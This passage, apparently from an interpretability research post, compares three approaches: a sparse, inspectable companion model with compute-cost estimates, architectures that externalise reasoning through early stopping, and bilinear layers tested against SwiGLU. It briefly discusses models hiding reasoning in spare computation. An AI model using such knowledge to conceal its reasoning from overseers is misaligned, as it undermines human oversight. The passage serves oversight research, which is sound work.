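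Building a separate, inspectable companion model leaves the main model's performance intact. Gao and colleagues hope to build one, a sparse model at the level of GPT-3, but training it could take a great deal of compute. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train. If sparse training still needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at that scale, the companion would take between $3\times10^{25}$ and $3\times10^{26}$ operations, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about $2\times10^{25}$ for GPT-4. Researchers also couldn't use the companion to directly study behaviour that appears only in more capable models. It makes more sense as a research tool that several labs fund than as one company's safeguard for its own product.

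Redesigning the main model offers the most direct benefit, because researchers then inspect the same model that people use, but it also risks the largest loss of capability. Some redesigns aim at readable text instead of readable activations. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a model that can stop computing at an intermediate layer and is rewarded in training for stopping early. This leaves less spare computation for hidden reasoning, which pushes more of the reasoning into written tokens.

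Among the redesigns meant to make internals readable, bilinear layers currently offer the most benefit relative to the capability lost. A lab could test them at increasing sizes, calculate how much extra compute would close the loss gap with SwiGLU at each size, and return to SwiGLU if that amount exceeds a limit set in advance.
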